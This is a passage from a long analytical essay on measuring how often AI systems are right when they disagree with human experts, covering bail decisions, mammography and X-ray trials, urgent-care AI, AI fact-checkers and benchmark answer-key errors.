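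An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. The city could have released everyone and seen misconduct from 14.7% of them, compared with 15.9% of the people the judges actually released. (The total amount of misconduct would still have risen, because more people would have been free to commit it.)

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though given the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from near zero to about 22%. But luck doesn't explain all the variation between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after accounting for statistical noise.

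These results depend on three main assumptions:

- **Cases reach judges by chance.** Once the researchers accounted for shift and time, defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges.
- **The lines can be extended to 100%.** Many judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants, so the lines didn't have to go far. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.
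- **Judges are trying to prevent misconduct.** A judge who cares mainly about violent crime might look unskilled on a measure that also counts missed court dates. Weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society barely changed the result, with 91% of judges doing worse.

A less reassuring limitation is that these judges had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. A doctor who examines a patient has a much better chance of noticing something like Meehl's broken leg. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that comparisons of judges with algorithms have had mixed results and that evidence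 on when overrides help is limited.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so their advantage didn't come from deferring to it more often. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict which judges were better. Only a background in law enforcement did. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

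The two groups also responded similarly to the facts that the algorithm used. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model for each group to predict its decisions from those facts alone, and the two models would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The gap in performance therefore seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm didn't have.

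The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult, or whose file noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, although these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

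Irrelevant events also affected the weaker judges more. After a case in which a defendant already out on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate didn't detectably change. The algorithm rated most of the extra people jailed as low-risk.

Because the data on individual judges were noisy, Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the "better" group if the probability that he or she was worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some judges in that group were therefore probably worse than the algorithm, although the group as a whole had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower.

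### Cancer warnings that doctors dismissed

Selective outcomes also affect ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish screening trial in which a consensus discussion decided which flagged women to recall for further tests. Dembrower and colleagues report what happened when only the AI or only one of the two radiologists flagged a mammogram:

| Flagged only by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Share of flagged women with a cancer found |
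|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Of the 1,886 women for whom the AI reported cancer and both radiologists disagreed, 86 were recalled after discussion, and 22% of those 86 had cancer. The AI was probably right less often across all 1,886, because the women recalled were presumably those whose scans looked the most suspicious. If 22% of all 1,886 had cancer, nearly 400 of the women who weren't recalled would have had it, far more than the 235 cancers found through all of the trial's recalls.

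The comparison between 22% and 3.4% is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 women, and a panel ranks them by how suspicious their scans look. Ten of the top 50 have cancer, as do five of the next 100. If the panel recalls only the top 50, 20% of the recalled women will have cancer, but if it recalls the top 150, 10% will. The AI flagged the same women in both cases, and only the panel's strictness changed. In the trial, the panel was about three times as strict with the AI's warnings as with a lone radiologist's.

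Counting the cancers found among all flagged women means the denominator doesn't depend on how strict the discussion was, but it misses any cancers among women dismissed in the discussion. The AI and the radiologists raised nearly equal numbers of flags, and the AI's led to 19 cancer diagnoses while the radiologists' led to 9. If both kinds of flag were equally likely to lead to a diagnosis, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

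If we assume only that the discussion was no worse than chance at choosing whom to recall, the dismissed women can't have had a higher cancer rate than the recalled ones. Under that assumption, the AI was right in 1.0% to 22% of these disagreements, and a lone radiologist in 0.5% to 3.4%. The ranges overlap, so the trial doesn't establish whose warnings were more reliable.

The researchers suggest that radiologists may trust an AI less than they trust each other. They acknowledge that the AI may have flagged signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they planned to check how many of the women dismissed at the discussion later developed cancer, which would help show whether the discussion was too strict.

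Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) have already done this kind of follow-up with a different AI, in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with a Google system. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to them. Because the mammograms were old, the researchers could see who had been diagnosed with cancer over the following 39 months.

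The arbitrators overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 2,400 women, 93 of whom (3.9%) turned out to have cancer. The published rates imply that about 0.6% of the women cleared by both the AI and the first human reader had cancer. The women the AI wanted to recall were therefore roughly six times as likely to have cancer as those cleared by both, even though 96% of these overruled recommendations were false alarms.

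Doctors had found 13 of the 93 cancers at the original screening. Another 28 caused symptoms before the next appointment, and 52 were found at the next routine screening, about three years later. Some of these later cancers may not have been visible at the time of the mammogram. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong places. If a warning counted as correct only when the AI marked the right place, its share of correct warnings would fall from 3.9% to about 2%.

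Not all of the 2,400 cases were disagreements between the AI and a human reader, because one centre sent every recall to arbitration, including those where the AI and the first reader agreed.

### Earlier studies of overrides

Researchers studied overrides long before they had good ways to handle missing outcomes. In 1989, the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that people do better by following a formula than by deciding when to depart from it. They explained that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries).

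Some of the best support comes from experiments in which the researchers knew every answer, so selective outcomes couldn't distort the result. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes one about baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The researchers gave people pairs of candidates and told them, correctly, that the player whose team had finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. Experts given a similarly accurate rule for telling neurosis from psychosis also did worse than the rule.

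A study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, reported by Dawes and colleagues, is weaker evidence than it looks. The parole board followed its interviewers' recommendations in all but one case. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted which parolees had got into trouble a year later, with correlations of at most 0.06. A formula based on three facts about each prisoner had a correlation of 0.22.

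But the researchers could follow only the 85% of prisoners who got parole. Suppose the interviewers could perfectly identify the most dangerous 15% but had no idea how the rest would behave. The board would have kept those 15% in prison, and the ratings of everyone else wouldn't have correlated with how they behaved. The study shows that the interviewers couldn't rank the people they had recommended for release, but not whether they were right not to recommend the others.

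Employers have the same difficulty, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers can compare managers instead of applicants. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires overall. This is evidence against frequent overrides, but it doesn't show how often individual overrides were wrong. It could also mislead if the managers who overrode most had the weakest applicants.

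Sales forecasts are easier to check, since a company usually learns what it sold whether it followed the model or the manager. If it orders too little and sells out, though, it doesn't know how much more it could have sold. Human judgment has a better record here. Dawes and colleagues cite Blattberg and Hoch (1990), who recommended relying on "50% model and 50% manager". The managers had information that the models lacked, as the better bail judges also seem to have had.

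Dawes and colleagues respond that an expert's extra information can often go into the model. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Its successor, APACHE-III, did better than such specialists at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. A record of successful overrides can therefore go out of date when the algorithm improves.

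### How to learn the missing outcomes

The most reliable remedy is to follow up a random sample of the cases that would otherwise have no outcome. In the Swedish trial, 1,800 of the women flagged only by the AI were dismissed at the consensus discussion. Suppose the researchers had offered further tests to 300 of them, chosen at random, and found six cancers. That would suggest about 36 cancers among the 1,800, which with the 19 already found makes 55 in 1,886. The AI would then have been right in about 2.9% of these disagreements, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 5%. Without the sample, the possible range is 1% to 22%.

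The dismissed cases chosen for follow-up have to be a random sample. If doctors follow up only the ones that still worry them, they will find cancer more often than it occurs among dismissed cases overall.

Another Swedish trial shows that this kind of follow-up is feasible. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invited women whose mammograms had been cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned the women who agreed either to have an MRI scan or to have none. Among the 559 women who had the scan, doctors found 36 cancers, a rate of 6.4%.

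That figure doesn't measure how often the AI is right when it contradicts radiologists, because a high score didn't always mean that the AI had detected signs of cancer. The score was designed partly to predict future risk and to identify breasts in which a mammogram could hide a tumour. Only 34% of the invited women took part, and they may not have been typical. But following the women assigned to no scan makes the trial more informative, because it shows how many cancers come to light without an MRI.

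Random follow-up is much harder to justify when the unobserved outcome could hurt someone else. A lender can approve a random sample of small loans it would normally refuse and treat the losses as the cost of learning whether they would be repaid, but a court can't release a random sample of people a judge considers dangerous. The court might be able to randomise the cases that the judge finds hardest to decide, but the result would apply only to those cases.

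Waiting longer takes fewer resources, and it works for cancer because a tumour will often become detectable later even if doctors dismissed the first warning. It doesn't help with a jailed defendant or a rejected job applicant, because the decision prevented the outcome.

If neither option is possible, an investigator can look for a natural experiment like the one in the bail study. Hospitals, banks and benefit offices may also assign cases to staff more or less by chance. The method needs staff whose approval rates differ widely, including some who approve nearly every case. If the most lenient loan officer approves only half of the applicants, extending the line to 100% approval is mostly guesswork. Everyone must also agree on which outcome matters.

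Any investigator can at least calculate bounds by assuming first that the AI was wrong in every disagreement with no known outcome, and then that it was right in all of them. For the bail algorithm, the bounds are 13% and 68%, too far apart to show whether the algorithm or the judges were usually right. Angelova and colleagues found that, under similarly cautious assumptions about jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Bounds this wide are still worth publishing next to a more precise estimate, because they show readers how much of its precision comes from assumptions rather than data.

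## Results from medical imaging and diagnosis

In published medical studies, AI was right in anywhere from under 1% to more than 75% of its disagreements with clinicians. Some systems were better than others, but much of the variation comes from which patients and experts the researchers chose and what they counted as a disagreement.

### The studies

In the Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists to read 500 women's mammograms without AI. The radiologists were consultants, senior residents (trainees in their final year) and junior residents. The researchers compared each reading with the output of FxMammo, a commercial system. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the other women had either a benign biopsy or two years of follow-up without a cancer diagnosis.

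Two studies used X-rays from emergency departments. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared a fracture detector called BoneView with radiologists' reports at a Budapest hospital. The radiologists had no access to BoneView in November 2023 but could choose to consult it in February 2024. *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution* (Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues, 2023) compared a French product, Milvue, with emergency doctors who had interpreted X-rays before a radiologist reported on them.

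AI can also check reports that radiologists have already signed. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used AI to check the reports for 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and found 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist employed by the software company judged that 47 of these (0.9%) were clinically relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. AI did no better in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, where the adjudicator almost always agreed with the original report.

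Two other studies compared whole consultations in online urgent care. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to a virtual clinic run with the Cedars-Sinai hospital group. The clinic's AI, made by K Health, combines older kinds of machine learning with rules based on medical guidelines, and isn't a language model. Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, tested Doctronic, a language-model system that interviewed 500 patients before a clinician saw them by video.

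| Study | AI compared with | Cases | Disagreement rate | Who or what decided | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | One consultant | 2,000 readings | 16% | Biopsy or follow-up | 174 of 319 (55%) |
| Goh and colleagues | One senior resident | 2,000 readings | 19% | Biopsy or follow-up | 238 of 380 (63%) |
| Goh and colleagues | One junior resident | 4,500 readings | 19% | Biopsy or follow-up | 560 of 838 (67%) |
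| Gurabi and colleagues, 2023 | Radiologist's report | 1,174 | 16% | One specialist radiologist | 81 of 182 (45%) |
| Gurabi and colleagues, 2024 | Radiologist's report, AI available | 1,143 | 13% | One specialist radiologist | 76 of 144 (53%) |
| Parpaleix and colleagues | One emergency doctor | 1,772 | 20% | Radiologist's report, partly reviewed | 155 of 349 (44%) |
| Topff and colleagues | Radiologist's report | 25,104 | 21% | Company's radiologist | 47 of 5,289 (0.9%) |
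| *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* | Radiologist's report, AI available | 650 | 84% | One thoracic radiologist | At most 2 of 546 (0.4%) |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | One physician, AI available | 461 visits | 43% | Two or three physicians | 71 of 199 (36%) |
| Hayat and colleagues | One clinician, AI available | 500 visits | 19% | One physician | 35 of 97 (36%) |

The percentages for the two emergency X-ray studies can be calculated from their published counts. In the urgent-care studies, "right" means that reviewers clearly preferred the AI's answer. They clearly preferred the human's answer in 40 of the 199 cases and 9 of the 97, so they favored the AI more often than the human even though it was "right" in only 36% of cases.

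### Base rate and enriched test sets

Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer. Researchers often enrich test sets this way because a realistic sample would contain too few cancers, but the results then don't apply directly to screening.

The published counts show how large the effect is. The four consultants made 1,000 readings of women with cancer and 1,000 of women without. In the first group, only the AI was right in 157 readings and only the consultant in 66. In the second, only the AI was right in 17 and only the consultant in 79. If 0.5% of the women had cancer, there would be 199 women without cancer for each woman with it, so each reading in the second group should count 199 times as much as one in the first:

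| | AI right in the study | AI right if 0.5% had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI reports cancer | 157 of 236 (67%) | 1% |
| Only the consultant reports cancer | 17 of 83 (20%) | 98% |
| All disagreements | 174 of 319 (55%) | 18% |

17 in 83 is therefore a sensible starting point only in a clinic where cancer is about as common as in the study. The recalculated 1% for cases flagged only by the AI matches the 1.0% observed in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial. The calculation assumes that radiologists report cancer just as readily when they see it less often.

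The emergency X-ray studies need less correction because they used ordinary patients. Doctors order these X-rays when they suspect an injury or illness, so abnormal findings are common. About 35% of the French cases were positive.

The base rate also explains part of the very low figure for chest X-rays. Topff and colleagues studied reports from a general hospital, where about 70% were normal, and a cancer centre, where about half were. Confirmed misses made up 0.5% of the discrepancies at the general hospital and 1.0% at the cancer centre. Even 1.0% is very low, so other factors must explain most of the result.

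### The experts' skill

The Singapore study best shows how much the choice of expert matters, because all the radiologists read the same mammograms and the AI's answers didn't change. Consultants were right in 82.3% of their readings, senior residents in 76.1% and junior residents in 75.8%. The AI was right in roughly 82% of cases, about as often as the consultants and clearly more often than the residents, so it was right in about half of its disagreements with consultants and nearly two thirds of those with residents.

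The 55% is too uncertain to show that the AI was better than the consultants. Even if all 319 disagreements were independent, the long-run share could be from 49% to 60%. The disagreements involved only 145 women, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The French emergency doctors weren't radiologists, but they were right in 90.3% of cases, compared with 88.1% for the AI, and in 56% of the cases where they disagreed with it. They had full access to medical records and could treat the X-ray as one piece of evidence among several. The Budapest radiologists did about as well against a different AI. When they worked without its help, they were right in 55% of the disagreements.

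In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, the AI was right in at least 76% of disagreements, but doctors' success in overriding it varied with seniority. Otology professors who rejected the AI's diagnosis ended up with the correct one in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents.

In Budapest, the AI won 45% of its disagreements with radiologists before they had access to its output and 53% afterward. A difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The increase is unexpected because radiologists who can consult an AI can adopt its good suggestions, which should make them harder for it to beat. The AI's accuracy also rose, from 90.7% to 94.1%. Radiologists' access to its output can't have changed what it detected, but the February cases may have been easier for it, or the specialist who set the reference standard may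 have judged them differently.

### Against a panel

Every row of the table compares AI with one person's answer or one signed report. Pauling and colleagues' study of children with brittle bones is a rare comparison with a consensus. When the AI disagreed with a large majority of radiologists, it was right 12% of the time.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for AI. The researchers gave ten language models the records, laboratory results and scans of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For 300 patients, two specialists reviewed the same material separately and then agreed on a diagnosis. Three AI models scored how closely each language model's diagnosis and the diagnosis made on the ward matched the specialists' diagnosis.

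The 300 patients included 161 chosen because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most strongly about them. The doctors and all ten models scored lower on these cases, but the doctors' scores fell more than those of nine of the models. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the panels sided with the models more often than with the ward doctors.

The researchers then chose the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the panels, and asked the two most senior panels to diagnose those patients again. Judged against the senior panels' diagnoses on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.1 scored 3.29, the original panels 2.57 and the ward doctors 2.25. Nine of the ten models outscored the original panels, one of them by only 0.03 points.

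This is good evidence that a language model can be right when it contradicts two specialists who have studied the case together. It doesn't show how often the model is right in such disagreements generally, because these were the 20 most extreme cases out of 300, where any serious mistakes by the panels were especially likely to turn up. Average scores also don't show in how many of the 20 cases each side scored higher. The senior panels could see both sides' diagnoses, and all three jury members were among the models being tested, though Bassett and colleagues found no sign that they favoured their own answers.

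A panel of two is also easier to beat than a majority of at least five out of seven, so this result doesn't contradict the 12% in the brittle-bone study.

### What counted as a disagreement

Hayat and colleagues used a language model to decide whether Doctronic's main diagnosis matched the clinician's. A physician then reviewed the 97 cases that the model marked as different and preferred Doctronic's diagnosis in 35 and the clinician's in 9. In 17, the physician couldn't decide. In the other 36, the two diagnoses were the same, as when the clinician wrote "viral infection" and Doctronic wrote "viral pharyngitis".

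The AI's success rate in those 97 cases depends on which ones are counted. The AI was better in 36% of all the apparent disagreements, 57% of the 61 that remain after removing the matching diagnoses, and 80% of the 44 in which the reviewer preferred one side. The 57% is closest to disagreement-conditional accuracy. The 80% is useful for comparing the two sides, but it would be misleading to tell a patient that the AI is right in four out of five disagreements when many of them couldn't be resolved.

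The Cedars-Sinai result also depends on which disagreements are counted. Zeltzer and colleagues counted a visit as a disagreement if the AI and the physician differed on the diagnosis group, a drug or its dose, a type of laboratory test, or a referral. Many of the resulting 199 disagreements were unimportant. In 111 of them, reviewers rated the two plans differently and thought at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these, which is 64% of the 111 but only 36% of all 199.

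The lung-nodule study defines agreement strictly, and even its category of important disagreements may be too broad. It generally considers a solid nodule actionable if it measures at least 6 mm, but its examples of missed actionable nodules include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm.

For the 0.9% figure on chest X-rays, Topff and colleagues counted a discrepancy as a success only if the radiologist had failed to report a finding that could affect the patient's care. They didn't count real abnormalities that the AI marked but that were already known or didn't matter, so the figure doesn't measure how often the AI correctly marked an abnormality. They also looked only for findings missing from the reports, so they didn't count cases where the AI correctly cleared an X-ray on which the radiologist had reported something.

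Vague reports created some false disagreements. If a radiologist wrote "known extensive disease" without listing each abnormality, the software could treat the unlisted ones as abnormalities the radiologist had missed. But in a sample of 529 reports, 18% contained such wording. Removing 18% of the discrepancies would raise the AI's success rate only from 0.9% to about 1.1%.

Topff and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hwang and colleagues that looked only at chest X-rays reported as normal. The AI found 103 relevant abnormalities that radiologists had missed and raised 591 false alarms, so it was right in about 15% of these conflicts. Using only normal reports avoids most of the confusion over how fully a radiologist described a known disease. However, the two studies also used different patients and reviewers.

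Some studies count missed disease but not false alarms. In February 2024, the Budapest AI found 57 fractures that the radiologist had missed, and the radiologist found 37 that the AI had missed. The AI was therefore right in 61% of these disagreements. But it also raised 31 false alarms that the radiologist didn't, and the radiologist raised 19 that the AI didn't. When these are included, the AI was right in 53% of disagreements.

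*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It covers 26 breast cancers on which an AI and human readers had differed. The AI had missed 15 and humans 11, with a cancer counted as missed by humans even if only one of several readers had overlooked it. The study is more useful for showing what each side misses. The cancers missed by the AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by humans, so a radiologist's report of a small lesion may deserve extra weight even if the AI has cleared the scan.

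Parpaleix and colleagues report that the AI was right in 155 of the 172 cases that the emergency doctors got wrong (90%). This figure is easy to mistake for the AI's success rate in disagreements, but it leaves out every disagreement in which the doctors were right. The doctors were right in 194 of the 211 cases that the AI got wrong (92%). The AI was therefore right in 155 of 349 disagreements, or 44%. The 44% is the relevant figure for a new X-ray, because nobody looking at it knows in advance that the doctor is wrong.

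### Who decided which side was right

The Singapore study is the only one in the table whose reference standard didn't depend on someone's judgment of the same images or consultation. The standards used in the other studies could favour either the AI or the experts.

In the lung-nodule study, the radiologists could see the AI's output before they signed their reports. The adjudicator then saw both the report and the AI's output, and knew which was which. The adjudicator sided with the radiologists in 544 of 546 disagreements, but for these two reasons that result is weaker evidence against the AI than the count suggests.

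The first reviewer in the chest X-ray study, a radiologist, spent about three seconds on each discrepancy on average and couldn't see the patient's earlier images. The hospitals reviewed the 47 cases that the radiologist selected, but nobody reviewed the 5,242 that the radiologist dismissed. If 1% of those were relevant misses, there would be another 52, more than doubling the total. The AI's success rate would still be only about 2%, so hurried reviewing can't explain most of the gap between this study and the others.

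Parpaleix and colleagues asked a senior radiologist to review cases in which the emergency doctor and the original radiologist disagreed. If those two agreed, their answer counted as correct, whatever the AI reported. The senior radiologist therefore reviewed all 155 disagreements with the AI that were decided in its favor, but at most 18 of the 194 decided against it. The doctor and the radiologist could have made the same mistake in some of the rest, which would mean the AI was right in more than 44% of the disagreements.

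In the Cedars-Sinai study, the reference standard may have favored the AI. Reviewers gave their highest rating to plans that followed medical guidelines, and the AI's rules were partly based on guidelines. The AI's advantage was greatest for urinary symptoms, where it got the better rating in 82% of visits with differing ratings. Physicians sometimes treated recurrent urinary infections without ordering the recommended tests. The AI got the better rating in 58% of such visits for respiratory symptoms and 50% for vaginal symptoms.

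The reviewers also read transcripts instead of watching the video, so they may have missed signs that the physician could see. They knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health employees took part in the review. More than half of the disagreements needed a third reviewer because the first two gave very different scores. The study has no data on what happened to the patients, so it can't show whether the AI's plans would have led to better health.

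The study by Hayat and colleagues has some of the same weaknesses. They were from the company that makes Doctronic, and the single reviewer could recognise the AI's notes by their style.

Even experts with no stake in the result may judge the same AI output differently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit in which three academic urologists used the same guidelines to assess an AI's warnings about 124 consultations. Their agreement on which warnings were meaningful was only slight to fair, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the standard.

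Following patients for longer avoids part of this problem. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE, a language-model system, interview 100 patients before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know who had produced each list rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists as similar in quality, although the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The similar ratings suggest that neither side was right much more often when they disagreed, but they don't show how often each was right. The doctors had also received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, so their diagnoses weren't independent of AMIE.

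### The AI's alarm threshold

Many medical AI systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive result. A lower threshold catches more disease but creates more disagreements in which the AI raises a false alarm.

The Singapore study used the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives the two rates equal weight however rare the disease is. As a result, the AI raised far more false alarms than the consultants. When half of the women had cancer, this only slightly reduced the share of disagreements in which the AI was right. At a base rate of 0.5%, those false alarms make up most of the disagreements and are the main reason the share falls to 18%. A stricter threshold that halved the false alarms raised only by the AI would increase the share to about 30%, but the AI would also miss more cancers.

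Thresholds also help explain why the two emergency X-ray systems performed so differently when they alone reported a problem. In November 2023, BoneView was right in 63 of 93 such cases (68%), while Milvue was right in 32 of 189 (17%). Milvue raised false alarms on about 14% of normal cases, compared with 6% for BoneView. Both studies counted "doubtful" results as positive, and Milvue marked nearly 12% of all its cases as doubtful. When only the human reported a problem, Milvue was right more often, in 123 of 160 cases (77%) compared with 18 of 89 (20%) for BoneView. The contrast disappears when both kinds of disagreement are combined, with Milvue right in 44% of cases and BoneView in 45%. The threshold isn't the only cause of the difference, since fractures made up more than half of the Budapest cases and the two studies used different reference standards.

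A system can also improve its record by not answering some cases. K Health's AI withheld its recommendations in 133 of 639 otherwise eligible visits because its confidence was too low. The study also included only symptoms for which earlier research had found the system to be accurate. The AI's 64% success rate in important disagreements therefore comes from cases to which it was relatively well suited. The figure applies to a clinic that uses the system in the same way, but not to one that requires an answer for every patient.

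### How old the systems are

Most of the imaging results come from systems that are several years old. The French study used version 1.8 of Milvue on X-rays from 2020, and the Dutch chest X-rays are from 2018 and 2021 to 2022. The Singapore radiologists did their readings in 2023 with version 1.1.0 of FxMammo. The Budapest study appeared in 2026 but tested version 2.6.0 of BoneView on images from 2023 and 2024. The lung-nodule study, also from 2026, doesn't name its product.

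K Health's urgent-care visits took place in mid-2024 and Doctronic's in March 2025. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newest models in the Johannesburg study came out in late 2025. None of these results comes from a language model released in 2026.

A newer model could do considerably better against the same experts, but its release date alone doesn't predict the result. Bassett and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had a 98% chance of being better than the original specialists on the 20 cases that the senior Johannesburg panels reviewed. Grok 4.1, released at about the same time, had a 40% chance.

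## Results from factual claims, answer keys and scientific papers

SAFE, an AI fact-checker, was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements with human annotators, who were crowd workers. That is a better record than most of the medical systems had against clinicians, but it reflects the annotators' accuracy as much as the AI's.

### SAFE against crowd workers

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, a system for checking long chatbot answers. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, checks whether it is relevant, and then uses Google searches to rate it as supported or not supported. Crowd workers had already rated 16,011 facts from biographies, and SAFE gave the same rating for 72% of them.

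The 100 sampled disagreements came from the other 28%, and SAFE was right in 76 of them. Conference slides by Wei and colleagues report that SAFE was right four times as often as the humans, so the humans were right in 19 and neither side was right in the other 5.

SAFE was about 16 percentage points more accurate than the annotators across all the facts, by the formula for questions with more than two answers: 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.19) = 0.16. The margin of error is about 4 points because the estimate is based on 100 checked cases.

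The annotators were wrong in 81 of the 100 disagreements, so they must have been wrong on at least 23% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.81), even if they made no mistakes where SAFE agreed with them. By the same reasoning, SAFE was wrong on at least 7%. If a professional had been wrong on only 5% of these facts, SAFE could have been right in at most about 43% of its disagreements with that person.

The first abstract of *Long-form factuality in large language models*, from March 2024, described the result as "superhuman rating performance". The version published at the NeurIPS conference has the same numbers but makes only the narrower, accurate claim that AI can "outperform crowdsourced human annotators".

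### An AI judge against fact-checkers

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with people who had fact-checking experience, using claims that chatbots had made about politics and current events. The judge used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the internet. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these, either the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one chatbot had said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

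Wilde and colleagues' figure shows only that the AI was right in at most 60% of the disagreements, because it combines false and ambiguous claims without giving the split. The experts were told to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and otherwise to call it true, even if it was ambiguous. Under that rule, the AI was wrong whenever it called an ambiguous claim false. If 50 of every 100 reviewed claims were false and 10 were ambiguous, the AI was right in half of the disagreements, but if 10 were false and 50 were ambiguous, it was right in only a tenth.

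The combined figure may be useful to an editor who wants to catch loosely worded claims, since both kinds of claim need rewriting. But someone deciding whether a claim is false needs a separate figure for each category.

Wilde and colleagues also report that roughly 85% of the AI's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. This figure includes the verdicts that the experts had agreed with from the start, which must have been about 62% of the total (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85), so it doesn't measure disagreements alone. Nobody reviewed the claims that the AI called true and the experts called false.

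The experts often disagreed with one another too, with an agreement score of only 0.39 out of 1. Most of their disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard, such as whether there was enough evidence that "most states" held a certain view. An AI that contradicted one of these experts might well have agreed with another.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests of AI, known as benchmarks, compare a model's answers with a fixed answer key, often written by experts, and count every disagreement as the model's error. The share of disagreements in which the key is wrong depends on the model as well as the key.

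Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent:

1. Only the model is right on 3% × 80% = 2.4% of questions.
2. Only the key is right on 97% × 20% = 19.4%.
3. The key is therefore at fault in 2.4 of every 21.8 disagreements, or 11%.

Now suppose a better model is wrong on only 2% of questions. Only the model is right on 2.9% and only the key is right on 1.9%, so the same key is at fault in 60% of disagreements. The table gives the results for other error rates:

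| Model's error rate | Key wrong on 1% | Key wrong on 3% | Key wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 11% | 31% |
| 10% | 8% | 22% | 50% |
| 5% | 16% | 37% | 68% |
| 2% | 33% | 60% | 84% |
| 1% | 50% | 75% | 92% |

Once a model makes fewer errors than the answer key, most of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. So an audit that found the key nearly always right when it disagreed with a 2023 model could be badly out of date for a 2026 model, even if the questions are the same.

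Two older multiple-choice benchmarks have fairly clean answer keys. For MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared 373 questions with expert reviews of them. The experts had labelled 9 (2.4%) as flawed. At that rate, if a model disagrees with the key on 10% of questions, flawed questions could account for at most 24% of those disagreements. If it disagrees on 4%, the limit is 60%.

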